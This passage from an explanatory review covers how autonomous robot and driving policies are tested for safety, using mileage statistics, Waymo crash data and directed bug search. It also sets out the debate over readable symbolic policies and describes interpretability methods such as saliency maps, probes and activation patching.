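*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to partial scores, so a robot that seats the rotor but leaves the ring loose scores higher than one that never touches the rotor. Using this extra information can reduce the number of trials. *AnyRank* (2026) compares several policies at once. Ten policies make 45 pairs, so a tester who accepted a 5% risk of error on each pair would probably draw some false conclusions. The method limits the total risk and shifts risk between comparisons as evidence comes in. According to *AnyRank*, robotics papers still typically use formulas that are accurate only for large samples, although hardware budgets are often too small to collect such samples.

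These methods give developers good evidence that one policy is better than another. But a certifier needs to know whether the better policy is good enough to work near people, and judging the risk of rare accidents takes far more evidence than any laboratory can collect.

### 275 million miles

Cars make the difficulty plain, because people are already fairly safe drivers per mile. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, start from the 32,719 deaths on US roads in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. They treat each mile as a trial and ask how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher. This is the calculation for the 300 trials, solved for n:

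$$n = \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1 - 1.09\times10^{-8})} \approx \frac{-2.996}{-1.09\times10^{-8}} \approx 275\ \text{million miles}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover the required distance. A single death along the way would raise that distance to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many, which would take the hundred cars 400 years. Injuries are more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so a test with no injuries would need only about four million miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone can't establish that such cars are safe before they are released.

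In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a mailing list on system safety calls this starting point unrealistic, because nobody builds a car without taking precautions that justify some confidence before it drives a mile. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a car's death rate is a tenth of the human rate, and think there is a 10% chance that it equals the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, Bayes' rule reduces the 10% to 4%. The miles are more useful when they add to earlier confidence. But the engineers must get their 90% from design reviews, simulations or other evidence, so they are no longer relying on the road record alone.

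### The driverless fleets

Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis, has now driven almost exactly the RAND distance. Its Safety Impact hub (2026) reports 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel up to June 2026. An independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), covers an earlier and smaller part of that record. Its researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, which gives the results in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

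| | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 | 271.3 million, up to June 2026 |
| Cities | San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin | The same four and Atlanta |
| Main result, against human drivers | 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police | 82% fewer crashes with any injury |
| More detail | 81% fewer injury crashes | 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death |

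The serious-injury figure reflects about three crashes, compared with the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had. The gains vary by crash type and city. By Waymo's count, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. Teoh and colleagues found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where they had little data.

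Comparing automated and human drivers takes judgement, because companies have had to report even scraped undercarriages, while people leave around half of all crashes unreported. IIHS researchers therefore read through 736 crash reports from several companies and kept the 22% that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo raises its human benchmark for injury crashes to allow for unreported ones, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out two other limits of the IIHS study. The cars stayed off freeways, where 22% of people's police-reported crashes happen, and they often drove empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82%. This is a fairly strong answer to the objection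 about empty cars.

Waymo itself considers the mileage too small to support a conclusion about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance, which is too few for a comparison to show much.

The larger difficulty is identifying which system the record measures. The hub combines the miles of many software and hardware releases and doesn't describe how the driver is built. In December 2025 the company said its driver uses large learned components that it trains together, but which also produce explicit descriptions of objects and road layout that other software can check. The cars use lidar and radar as well as cameras, and can ask remote staff for help with a confusing scene. Both studies therefore measure a structured system with human support. Their results are good evidence for that system in those cities, but lend little support to a single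 network that steers from camera images.

No comparable record exists for such a network. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and according to IIHS only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. Tesla, which promotes the single-network design, is also testing driverless cars, but outsiders can't calculate their crash rate. Before each software release, Waymo reviews the new software against separate acceptance criteria rather than relying on past mileage. It then uses the crash record to check that the review works.

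### Searching for failures that were avoidable

Random trials also tend to miss rare failures. If a policy fails in one of 10,000 starting situations, then 300 random trials have only a 3% chance of including that situation. Jörg Hoffmann's group at Saarland University, which works on learned policies in AI planning, deliberately searches for such situations.

The group first had to decide which failures were the policy's fault, so in 2022 Marcel Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues defined a bug as a state in which the policy does worse than some other policy could. In the nine-cell Sokoban room with the goal in cell 3, there are 64 positions with the box off the goal. In 40 of them the box is against the left or bottom wall and no policy could win, so counting those failures as bugs would blame the policy for an impossible task. Only the other 24, with the box in cell 2, 5 or 6, can reveal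 a bug.

In a room this small, a tester can try all 24. For larger problems, the team's program moves through the possible states at random, favoring states where the policy does badly or that differ from those already tried. It runs the policy from each state it collects. When the policy fails, the program has to determine whether success was possible, for example by having a planner look for a solution. The team found more bugs with these preferences than without them.

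Planners can be too slow for this last step, and a method from Hasan Ferit Eniser, Hoffmann and colleagues, also from 2022, does not need them. The tester takes a problem that the policy has solved and makes it easier, for instance by removing a wall or a second box from a Sokoban room. The moves that solved the original problem would still work, so if the policy fails on the easier one, it could have avoided the failure. The team found avoidable failures in policies for three simple games.

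People can also help search for failures. Gros, Groß and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Analysis of Action Policy Behavior*, trained a network to drive through traffic on a grid with patches of ice and sand. Their tool marks the places on the map where the car crashed or was up to three steps from a crash, and lets the user replay each run. In a study with 68 students, half used the tool and half used a plain display of the runs. When the students looked for examples of different kinds of failure, such as an avoidable accident or one caused by ice, those with the tool gave about 15% more correct answers and explained them better. When they classified situations the researchers had picked, the tool's advantage was not statistically significant.

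Directed testing is a good way to find the rare failures that random trials miss, and it needs no access to the network's internals. But it doesn't measure how often a policy will fail in use, because it deliberately looks for situations that cause failures. Twenty bugs found this way might mean a crash every day or one in a century, and a tester would have to know how often each situation occurs in use to tell which. Failures may also exist even when the search finds none, which is one reason some researchers want proofs.

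The search also needs a simulator in which the tester can set up any situation. A Sokoban simulator needs only a few written rules. For a robot that acts from camera images, the simulator must also render each scene, and a policy may fail on the rendered images but succeed in the real room, or the reverse. If nobody built a wet floor into the simulator, the search will never test the robot on one.

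## The view that decisions should pass through symbols people can read

In the nine-cell Sokoban room, an inspector could trace the symbolic planner's bad move to a false fact or a missing precondition and fix the error. Some researchers think people need this ability for any policy whose mistakes could hurt someone, however good its record. They disagree about how much of the policy must be readable.

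The stronger version of this view is that a policy should make its decisions through a structure people can read, such as a short list of rules or a plan built from named facts. The weaker version is that a network may compute in any way, as long as people can get explanations from it and give it advice in terms they already use.

### Readable decisions

The best-known argument for the stronger position is Rudin's (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Suppose a company explains a black box with a second, simpler model. If the simple model matched the black box on every input, people could use it instead. If it matches on 90% of inputs, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and nobody knows which. Even when the outputs match, the explanation can be false. A program that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record may give nearly the same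 answers as a rule based on race, because race correlates with both, but it would be wrong to say that the program uses race.

Rudin also denies that readable models have to be less accurate. COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest, takes in more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules did about as well. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. An algorithm called CORELS found this list by minimising

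$$\text{share of wrong predictions} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

With λ set to 0.01, the list gains a rule only if that rule reduces error by at least one percentage point. Readability can also improve accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, but being able to read the models helped the team find faults in the data, and fixing those faults improved the predictions significantly.

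Rudin therefore suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. Under a milder proposal, organisations that introduce a black box would have to report the accuracy of readable alternatives.

The evidence for equal accuracy comes mostly from tables with meaningful columns, such as age and number of arrests. A camera image has no such columns. Rudin expects that computer vision models can also have some kinds of readability without losing accuracy, but finds these kinds much harder to define. To apply the argument to a robot, engineers first have to turn pixels into readable symbols, such as "the box is in cell 5".

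### A readable interface

Kambhampati and colleagues hold the weaker position. They leave open whether an intelligent system needs symbols for its own calculations, but argue that people need them to interact with it. They think that exchanging raw data instead, such as marked regions in images or recordings of movements, puts an intolerable burden on people. An operator who wants a wheel loader to stay out from under raised loads can say so in one sentence. Teaching the same rule by repeatedly choosing the better of two video clips could take all day, and the operator still wouldn't know whether the loader had learned that rule or a similar one. They accept that raw demonstrations suit skills people can't put into words, and want symbols in addition.

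One of their systems, EXPAND, passes such advice to a network that works from pixels. A person training an agent names the objects that matter for a decision, and an object detector converts the names into regions of the image, so the person no longer has to draw the regions by hand on every image. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) worked in the other direction, from the network to symbols. In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, they looked for object properties and relations in the hidden layers of OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, so that a symbolic reasoning program could monitor what the robot was doing.

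Rudin's objection applies to any such interface, because a second model produces the symbols on the screen, and they may not match what the network computes. Defenders of the weaker position therefore have to show how far people can rely on those symbols.

### Planning with symbols learned from images

If the symbols are to guide the decision itself, somebody or something has to produce them. Asai, Kajino and colleagues (2021), in *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space*, built a system called Latplan that does this without human labels:

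1. It receives pairs of pictures, each showing a puzzle before and after one move.
2. A network compresses each picture into a row of bits, and its second half redraws the picture from them. Training reduces the difference between the picture and the redrawing, so the bits have to record what is in the scene.
3. Another part of the network sorts the changes between rows into actions. For each action it learns which bits must be on or off beforehand and which bits the action switches.
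4. The system writes all this out in PDDL, the standard language for planning problems. Given a starting picture and a goal picture, an ordinary planner searches for a sequence of actions, and the network redraws each step as an image.

Latplan found valid plans for 39 of 40 Sokoban problems. The test was easier than this result suggests, because all the problems began from one level, the goals were only 7 or 14 moves away, and none of the goals was the level's actual solution. Across all the team's puzzles, the same planner setting produced 270 plans, of which 256 were valid. The other 14 obeyed the learned rules but showed something that couldn't happen in the real puzzle.

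A Sokoban player would not recognise Latplan's version of the rules, which has 47,495 actions where the hand-written version earlier needed only two, Move and Push. The actions are defined over bits with names like z16 and z36, and Asai and colleagues warn that these bits need not correspond to human concepts. *Plausibility-Based Heuristics for Latent Space Classical Planning* (2023) notes that nobody can interpret such a plan directly, so people are shown it as a series of pictures. Latplan's symbols let a planner search for a plan, but they don't much help a person who wants to inspect it.

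*STRIPS-WM* (Ajith and Chamzas, 2026) does better than Latplan on tasks where a robot rearranges objects. Besides the images, the system receives the number of the action carried out between two images. It groups images into abstract states, and a solver then looks for a set of true-or-false facts, still without names, and preconditions and effects for every action that together account for the recorded transitions. Preconditions are hard to learn because the recordings contain only actions that worked, and a rule with no preconditions fits all of them. A planner with such a rule would let the Sokoban agent walk through boxes. The system therefore treats an action that was never recorded in a given state as probably impossible there, and lets the solver make exceptions at a penalty.

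Vision-language models can name the symbols. *From Pixels to Predicates* (Athalye, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) starts from a handful of demonstrations by a person, recorded from the person's point of view. A vision-language model suggests statements that might matter, usually more than a hundred, such as NoObjectsOnTop(table), and labels each one true or false in each image. A search program tries combinations of these statements and keeps a small set that the model labels consistently and that makes planning efficient. It then uses this set to learn the preconditions and effects of each skill. In a new room, the vision-language model labels the current image, and a planner uses those labels to choose a sequence of skills.

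The team tested this with a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. After six demonstrations of tidying and wiping tables, the method produced a correct plan in all 15 tests with new objects, rooms or goals. A vision-language model that received the same demonstrations and planned directly did so in 11. On a harder task with a juicing machine, the scores were 10 and 5. The tests were few, and the scores count correct plans rather than completed jobs. A simulated burger kitchen shows why the symbols helped. In about half the tests, the agent started with something in its hand, which never happened in the demonstrations. The direct planner tried to pick up the next item anyway. The symbolic system had invented a HandEmpty fact, so its planner put down the item it was holding.

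A readable plan can also include steps for people to carry out. In *TANDEM* (2026), a vision-language model writes definitions such as IsOpen(x), "x is open", and adds plan steps in which a human operator controls the robot. The planner treats lifting a box's lid by remote control like any other action, with preconditions and an effect, so anyone reading the plan can see in advance when the operator will be needed.

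### Copying a network into a decision tree

Engineers who already have a well-trained network may prefer to copy its behaviour into a readable form. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, do this with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about numbers, such as whether a ball is left of a certain point. Each answer leads to another question or to an action.

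Their algorithm, VIPER, extends DAgger, with the network as the expert. The tree plays some games, the network gives its own choice for each state the tree got into, and the algorithm trains a new tree on all the answers so far. VIPER improves on this by concentrating on the states where a mistake would be expensive. It draws each state *s* for training with a probability proportional to

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

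where V(s) is the score the network expects if it continues with its own choices, and Q(s, a) is the score if it first takes action *a*.

Suppose a Sokoban win scores 100 points minus one for each move, and an unsolvable position scores 0. With the agent in cell 7, the box in cell 5 and the goal in cell 3, the quickest solution takes five moves, so V is 95. The worst move is to bump into a wall, which wastes a move and leaves 94, so the weight is 95 − 94 = 1. With the agent in cell 2 instead, the quickest solution takes six moves, so V is 94. But stepping down pushes the box against the bottom wall and makes the position unsolvable, so the weight is 94 − 0 = 94. The second position therefore appears in training 94 times as often as the first.

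This makes the trees much smaller. For the Atari game Pong, VIPER matched the network's perfect score with a tree of 769 nodes, while plain DAgger needed 7,967. The tree copies a network that plays from images, but its own input is seven numbers describing the position and motion of the ball and paddle, which a separate step has to extract from the image.

A patient person can follow one decision through a tree of 769 nodes, with its 384 questions and 385 possible endings, but can't hold the whole policy in mind. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this criticism, and notes that VIPER was designed to produce trees that a computer could check rather than trees that people could read. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) adds that smaller trees can sometimes perform as well as VIPER's. Some researchers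 write policies as short programs instead, although Bastani and colleagues report that an early attempt did worse than neural networks even at balancing a pole on a cart.

Small trees can be easy to repair. For a simplified Pong, VIPER produced a 31-node tree that never lost in testing. A checking program then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle wavered and could miss the ball. The team found the part of the tree responsible and added one test at the top that moves the paddle a safer way. A second check found no position from which the tree could lose. The usual remedy for a network would have been to retrain it on more data.

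### Answering "why not my plan?"

People often ask for an explanation because they expected the agent to do something else. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) presents a system that answers such questions without changing how the agent makes decisions. The user proposes an alternative plan, and the system explains in the user's vocabulary why that plan would fail or have a higher total cost than the agent's plan.

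One of their test games is a version of Sokoban in which the agent has to turn on a switch before it can push the box. The agent walks to the switch first, and a user who doesn't know the rule asks why it didn't go straight to the box. The system runs the user's plan in a simulator and finds the first action that fails, the push. It lists the user's concepts that were false at that moment, since one of them may be the missing precondition. Then it wanders through nearby states and looks for ones where a push works. Any concept that is false in such a state can't be a precondition, so the system crosses it off. With three invented candidates, the process might look like this:

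| False when the push failed | First working push | Second working push | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The switch is on | True | True | Possible precondition |
| The agent is above the box | True | False | Crossed off |
| The box is next to a wall | False | | Crossed off |

The user learns that the push failed because the switch was off. If the system rules out every concept, it reports that the vocabulary is too small to explain the failure.

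A concept can survive by luck, so the system also calculates how likely the explanation is to be right. Let *p* be the probability, before any sampling, that a concept is a precondition, and *q* the share of all states in which it is true. If it was true in all *n* states where the action worked, and the system detects it without error, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{precondition}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,q^{n}}$$

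With *p* at one half, a concept that holds in 30% of states reaches a probability of 99.8% after five successful pushes. One that holds in 99% of states reaches only 51%, because it would have been true anyway. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the probability of one correct explanation stayed at about 51% for this reason, even though the system had ruled out all the alternatives. The full calculation allows for errors in detecting the concepts, and the system can withhold explanations below a chosen probability. This partly answers Rudin's complaint that nobody knows which explanations are wrong.

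The method also handles plans that work but cost too much. In another Sokoban variant, a push from a pink cell costs 10 instead of 1. The system looks for the lowest cost of an action *a* among the sampled states where a concept *c* is true:

$$C_{\min}(c,a) = \min\{\,C(s,a) : c \text{ is true in } s\,\}$$

Suppose the agent's plan costs 9 and the user's plan has five steps, one of them a push from a pink cell. If that push costs at least 10 and each other step costs at least 1, the user's plan costs at least 10 + 4 × 1 = 14. To explain why the user's plan costs more, the system only has to mention the pink cell. With a small sample, the system may miss a lower-cost case and overestimate this minimum, which is another reason to report a probability.

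Graduate students supplied the vocabulary for the Sokoban games by trying them and describing what they thought mattered. The team chose the concepts for Montezuma's Revenge. Other students then compared these explanations with plainer ones that only named the failing action or listed the cost of each step. They preferred the version with the missing precondition in 19 of 20 choices about failed actions in Montezuma's Revenge, and the version with concepts in 16 of 20 choices about costs in Sokoban. In a further experiment, students played the switch game and got an explanation each time they broke the rule. Those who were given the missing precondition finished in 44 seconds on average, compared with 134 seconds for those given a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image to which a network's output is most sensitive. The map highlighted the switch but didn't show that it had to be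 on.

This is good evidence that such explanations teach people the rules of a task, but they reveal less about the policy. The system gets its answer from the simulator, so it would give the same explanation for a network that had learned the rule and for one that had only learned to visit the switch. It also needs a simulator in which it can try the alternative, and few people have one for a setting like a cluttered kitchen.

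### The opacity may move into perception

All these methods need something to convert an image into facts or numbers, and in a robot this is usually another neural network. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* notes that recent work on readable policies tends to assume a deep network that extracts objects from the image. A critic can reasonably question whether a clear rule helps if the facts it acts on come from a black box.

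The evidence supports the critic's diagnosis. Athalye and colleagues found that every real-world failure of their system came from the vision-language model mislabelling a fact. The model can answer "unknown", but the system treats that as "false", so the planner can't distinguish a closed juicer from one that wasn't clearly visible. Mislabelling remains a problem even when accuracy on single facts is high. Sreedharan and colleagues detected 32 concepts in the pink-cell game with an average accuracy of 99.34%. If the errors are independent, all 32 labels are right in only about 81% of images, although many of the errors will not affect the plan.

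Some facts a planner needs aren't in the image. *PDDL-ART* (2026) gives the example of a robot that changes an engine's oil. The cap is fastened both before and after the job, so a planner whose goal is IsFastened(cap) could correctly return an empty plan. It needs a fact such as IsOpenedOnce(cap), which no single photograph can show. Chavan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation*, give their robot a written memory of completed steps to supply such facts.

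Defenders reply that a wrong fact is much easier to find than a wrong weight. If a plan fails because JuiceMachineOpen was wrongly marked true, anyone who can see the machine can notice the mistake, and engineers can test that label on a thousand photographs. They can also break up difficult concepts. *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) argues that vision-language models are unreliable at judging a logically complex concept in one step. It proposes asking them only simple questions and combining the answers with written rules, which also carry the uncertainty of each answer to the conclusion.

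This reply is convincing for facts with plain names that people can check, but not for Latplan's bits, and it doesn't cover the robot's movement. In the robot systems that use named facts, the plan may include the step "place the cup under the spout", but a separate skill, often another network, controls how the arm moves there. The arm could knock over a jug on the way even if every fact in the plan was correct.

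### What readable structure costs

The other main objection is that readable structure makes a policy worse, or that people have to build it by hand. The loss was small in VIPER's tests. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, a decision tree scored 4,014 against the network's 4,189, though it needed 9,757 nodes. But this test used no images, because the simulator directly supplied the positions and speeds of the robot's body and joints.

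*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) directly compares a VLA with a neuro-symbolic system, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols. Both worked from camera images on a version of the Towers of Hanoi, in which a simulated robot arm moves a stack of blocks from one platform to another and must never place a larger block on a smaller one. The VLA was Physical Intelligence's π0, from 2024, which the team trained further on 300 demonstrations of the puzzle. The neuro-symbolic system learned planning rules from 50 demonstrations of simple stacking, used a network to locate the blocks, and carried out each step with a small learned policy. The team also tested a version of π0 that received the correct plan one instruction at a time.

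| | Neuro-symbolic | π0 | π0 with the correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Three blocks | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four blocks, absent from training | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Training time | 34 minutes | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| Training energy | 0.85 MJ | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ |

The reliability of single moves explains most of the gap between the two systems on three blocks, more than planning does. Three blocks take seven moves, and if each move succeeds independently 87% of the time, all seven succeed 38% of the time, close to π0's 34%. At 99% per move the figure is 93%, close to the other system's 95%. This check is rough because π0's failures clustered in the first few moves, but it agrees with the team's finding that π0 mostly failed by missing its grasps and seldom by choosing the wrong order. A plan doesn't help a robot that can't carry it out, and the version with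 the correct plan did worst of all.

The four-block puzzle takes 15 moves, and poor grasping doesn't fully explain π0's failures on it. With an 87% success rate per move, π0 should have finished about one game in eight, but it finished none. It appeared to repeat the three-block solution, carrying the first block to the right-hand platform instead of the middle one. The planner handled the extra block because the rules hadn't changed. The four-block result is the better evidence for symbols, although the puzzle suits them unusually well.

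The study has other limits. The neuro-symbolic system got extra help, because people labelled the high-level states in its demonstrations and the team trained its detector to estimate the blocks' positions. π0 is now two years old, and its training software applied a conversion meant for a different kind of action data. The team kept this default setting, but reports that switching it off didn't change the overall pattern.

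Results on other tests are mixed. *NS-VLA* (2026) adds a symbolic plan of basic actions to a VLA and tests it on LIBERO-Long, a set of simulated manipulation tasks with several stages. Once the robot had completed the first stage, this system finished 57.9% of the tasks, against 25.0% and 40.9% for two kinds of VLA without the symbolic part. However, *PRICE the Action Chunks* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to further train a VLA whose policy receives only text and images, which raises its success rate on LIBERO-Long from 17.3% to 97.6%. A policy without a symbolic planner can therefore become very good at long simulated tasks. The two papers measure success differently and didn't test each other's systems, so their figures don't show which design is better.

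*ViPlan* (2025) compares using vision-language models to plan directly with using the same models only to check facts in the image for a symbolic planner. On problems with stacked blocks, the symbolic method solved 46% and the direct method 9%. *ViPlan* attributes this gap partly to the facts being easy to read from the images. The symbolic method did not show the same advantage in simulated household tasks, so which method is better depends on the domain.

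Building the structure takes less work than it used to. Duggan and colleagues wrote no rules for their puzzle, and Athalye and colleagues needed six to ten demonstrations for each real-world task. But Athalye and colleagues also needed people to provide the robot's skills in advance and to describe every relevant object in each new scene, which they say can be time-consuming. Rudin accepts that readable models can take considerable effort and expertise, but argues that in high-stakes decisions an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model. This argument is easier to accept for a loader that will repeat one job for years than for a household robot that encounters new objects every day.

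No existing study separates the value of the symbols from the quality of the robot's movements. Researchers could do this by running two controllers, one of them a current VLA trained further by reinforcement learning, each with and without a symbolic planner. All four systems would need the same cameras and demonstrations, and the researchers would have to count the hours people spent on labels and object descriptions. The tasks should include some with clear rules, such as assembling a pump, and some where people lack good names for what matters, such as folding a crumpled shirt. Detecting a difference of about ten percentage points in success rate would take several hundred trials per system.

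Rudin's argument also concerns what people can do after a failure, so success rates alone wouldn't settle it. The researchers could plant the same kinds of fault in every system, such as mistaking glass for empty space, and time how long engineers take to find and repair them. If the engineers were just as quick with the end-to-end policies, the case for making robots decide through symbols would be much weaker.

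## The view that the trained network can be explained

Interpretability researchers want to keep the network that performs best and find out how it works. Their main argument is that a computer can record every value the network calculates between the image and the movement, run the same image again with one value changed, and compare the two movements. Nobody can rerun a person's decision like this. These tests don't alter the network itself, so the robot loses no performance.

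A post-hoc explanation is an account of a policy's decision that someone produces by examining the policy after training. Rudin objected that a simpler second model can match a black box's outputs and still be wrong about how the black box produces them. Defenders reply that they can test an explanation on the original network. If they think a certain value in the network makes an agent push a box to the right, they can change that value and see where the box goes.

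Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of actions or a whole policy. The choice of method also depends on whether the user has access to the network's internal values. Probes, patching and steering require that access, while saliency maps, policy summaries and written reasons need only the network's inputs and outputs, or little more.

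### Blurring the picture

To make a saliency map, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur a small patch of the image, run the network again and measure how much its output changes. Let *I* be the current frame, *A* a blurred copy of it, and *M* a mask that is close to 1 at the pixel (i, j) and fades to 0 a few pixels away. The altered frame is

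$$\Phi(I,i,j) = I\odot(1-M) + A\odot M$$

where ⊙ multiplies the images pixel by pixel. The altered frame is therefore blurred around (i, j) and unchanged elsewhere. The saliency of that spot is

$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(\Phi(I,i,j)) \big\rVert^2$$

where π<sub>u</sub> stands for the network's scores for the possible actions.

Suppose the Sokoban agent that stepped down from cell 2 and ruined the puzzle had scores of 1, 0, 4 and 1 for up, right, down and left, and that blurring the box changes them to 2, 3, 1 and 1. The differences are −1, −3, 3 and 0, and the saliency is half the sum of their squares, or 9.5. If blurring a far corner lowers only the score for "down", from 4 to 3.8, the saliency there is 0.02. On the map, the box would be bright and the corner dark. Greydanus and colleagues test every fifth pixel in each direction of an 80 by 80 image, which takes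 256 blurs per frame.

The method blurs the patch because a grey square would add edges that the network might react to. An older method calculates how the network's output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. It is faster, but its maps are harder to read, partly because the changes it considers may produce images that never occur in the game.

One of their agents beat the built-in opponent at Pong more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. While the ball approached, the map showed the agent's own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. The team concluded that the agent had learned a fixed routine that exploited a predictable opponent. Another possible explanation is that the network's memory of earlier frames, which the blur leaves untouched, already contained the ball's path.

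A second experiment is more convincing because the team had added the feature that the maps were supposed to find. They trained one agent with a few extra pixels at the top of each frame that showed an expert's next move, and another with random pixels in the same place. The team couldn't tell the agents apart by watching them play, but the maps clearly showed which one relied on the hints.

A map shows where a network is sensitive, but people still have to work out why, as the players in Sreedharan and colleagues' switch game had to.

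### Picking out the decisions that matter

A new supervisor of a wheel loader could watch it work for a week and see nothing but ordinary scoops. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, propose a short film of the moments when the choice of action makes the most difference. They measure the importance of a state *s* as

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where Q(s, a) is again the score the agent expects if it first takes action *a*. A driver who could turn at this corner or the next with the same arrival time is in an unimportant state. A driver approaching a motorway exit is in an important one.

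For an agent that always picks the action with the highest Q, this is the weight VIPER uses to choose training examples. A one-clip film of the nine-cell Sokoban room would therefore show the position from which one step down makes the puzzle unsolvable.

Amir and Amir ran a Pac-Man agent through 50 games and made a film from five clips of 40 steps each. Once the film is full, a more important moment replaces the least important one. The five most important moments may all look alike, so a second version of the method compares the importance of each new moment only with that of the most similar clip in the film. Both versions helped people judge which agents were stronger.

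The weakness of this method is that it uses the agent's own estimates to choose what goes into the film. If the network gives similar scores to a fatal push and a harmless step, the program will treat the position as unimportant and leave out a mistake the supervisor should see. The map of critical situations by Gros and colleagues doesn't have this problem, since it calculates the time to a collision from the positions and speeds of the cars. A policy trained only by imitation has no Q-values, so someone would have to train another network to estimate them.

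### Writing down reasons before acting

Some driving models generate a few lines of reasoning before they steer, for example that a van is blocking the lane and the car will wait for a gap in the oncoming traffic. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from NVIDIA, describes a vision-language-action model of this kind, in which a vision-language model generates the reasons and a separate decoder generates the path. NVIDIA trained it on examples in which software, with help from people, had linked each driving decision to its causes. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for good reasoning, as judged by another large model, and for agreement between its reasoning and its driving.

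Anyone can read such text, and engineers can compare it with the traffic rules. But text that matches what the car does may not give the cause. A car that writes "slowing for the cyclist" and then slows down passes the check even if a red light made it brake. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 171 papers on reasoning in driving, warns that text may only rationalise an action that a separate planner or action head produced. It also notes that words group things differently from actions. A rubbish bin and a stalled car have little in common in language, but a driver has to steer around both.

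Generating written reasons also takes time. In one comparison that Tang and colleagues cite, a model that wrote out its reasons scored 88.29 on a planning test and took 6.58 seconds. OneVL, which replaces the text with a few internal values, scored 88.84 in 4.46 seconds. Some developers now use written reasons only during training. The driving may be just as good, but passengers no longer get a written explanation.

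### Reading internal values

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's recorded internal values. To find out whether a network represents the direction in which a box will move, they collect the values *g* from many games, label each example with the direction the box actually took, and fit one list of weights *w* for each answer *k*:

$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

A probe's prediction is the answer it scores highest. The probe could compute that answer itself rather than read it from the network, so researchers train a second probe on the raw input. If the second probe does much worse, the network has probably computed the answer. Lu and colleagues used probes in this way to look for object relations in OpenVLA.

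Even a good probe shows only that the network's activations contain the information, and the network may never use it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change those activations and see whether the policy's actions change.

### Patching

Activation patching is the standard intervention. Suppose a robot has to put a mug on the left plate. Researchers run the network once with the correct instruction and record its internal values. They run it again with "right" in place of "left". Then they repeat the second run, but replace the values at one layer with those recorded in the first. If the arm now heads for the left plate, that layer carries the information that distinguishes left from right.

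For a layer ℓ with internal values *a*, the effect is

$$\text{effect}(\ell) = M(a_\ell \leftarrow a_\ell^{\text{clean}}) - M(a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}})$$

where *M* is some measure of the output. Wulff and Cangelosi, who patched the action modules of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, used the flow-matching error relative to the original demonstration. If the error was 0.50 with the wrong instruction and 0.20 after the patch, the effect would be −0.30.

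Each layer and position needs its own run. GR00T's action module has 32 layers, so with 50 positions in each, a complete search would take 1,600 runs for a single pair of instructions. Attribution patching is a cheaper approximation. It uses the gradient ∇*M*, which gives the rate at which the output measure changes with each internal value:

$$\text{effect}(\ell) \approx (a_\ell^{\text{clean}} - a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}})^{\top}\,\nabla_{a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}} M$$

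Two ordinary runs and one backward pass through the network give an estimate for every layer at once. The estimate assumes that the measure keeps changing at its initial rate, an assumption that may be badly wrong. If *M* = 1 − *a*² and the patch raises *a* from 0 to 1, the true effect is −1, but the estimate is zero because the gradient at *a* = 0 is zero.

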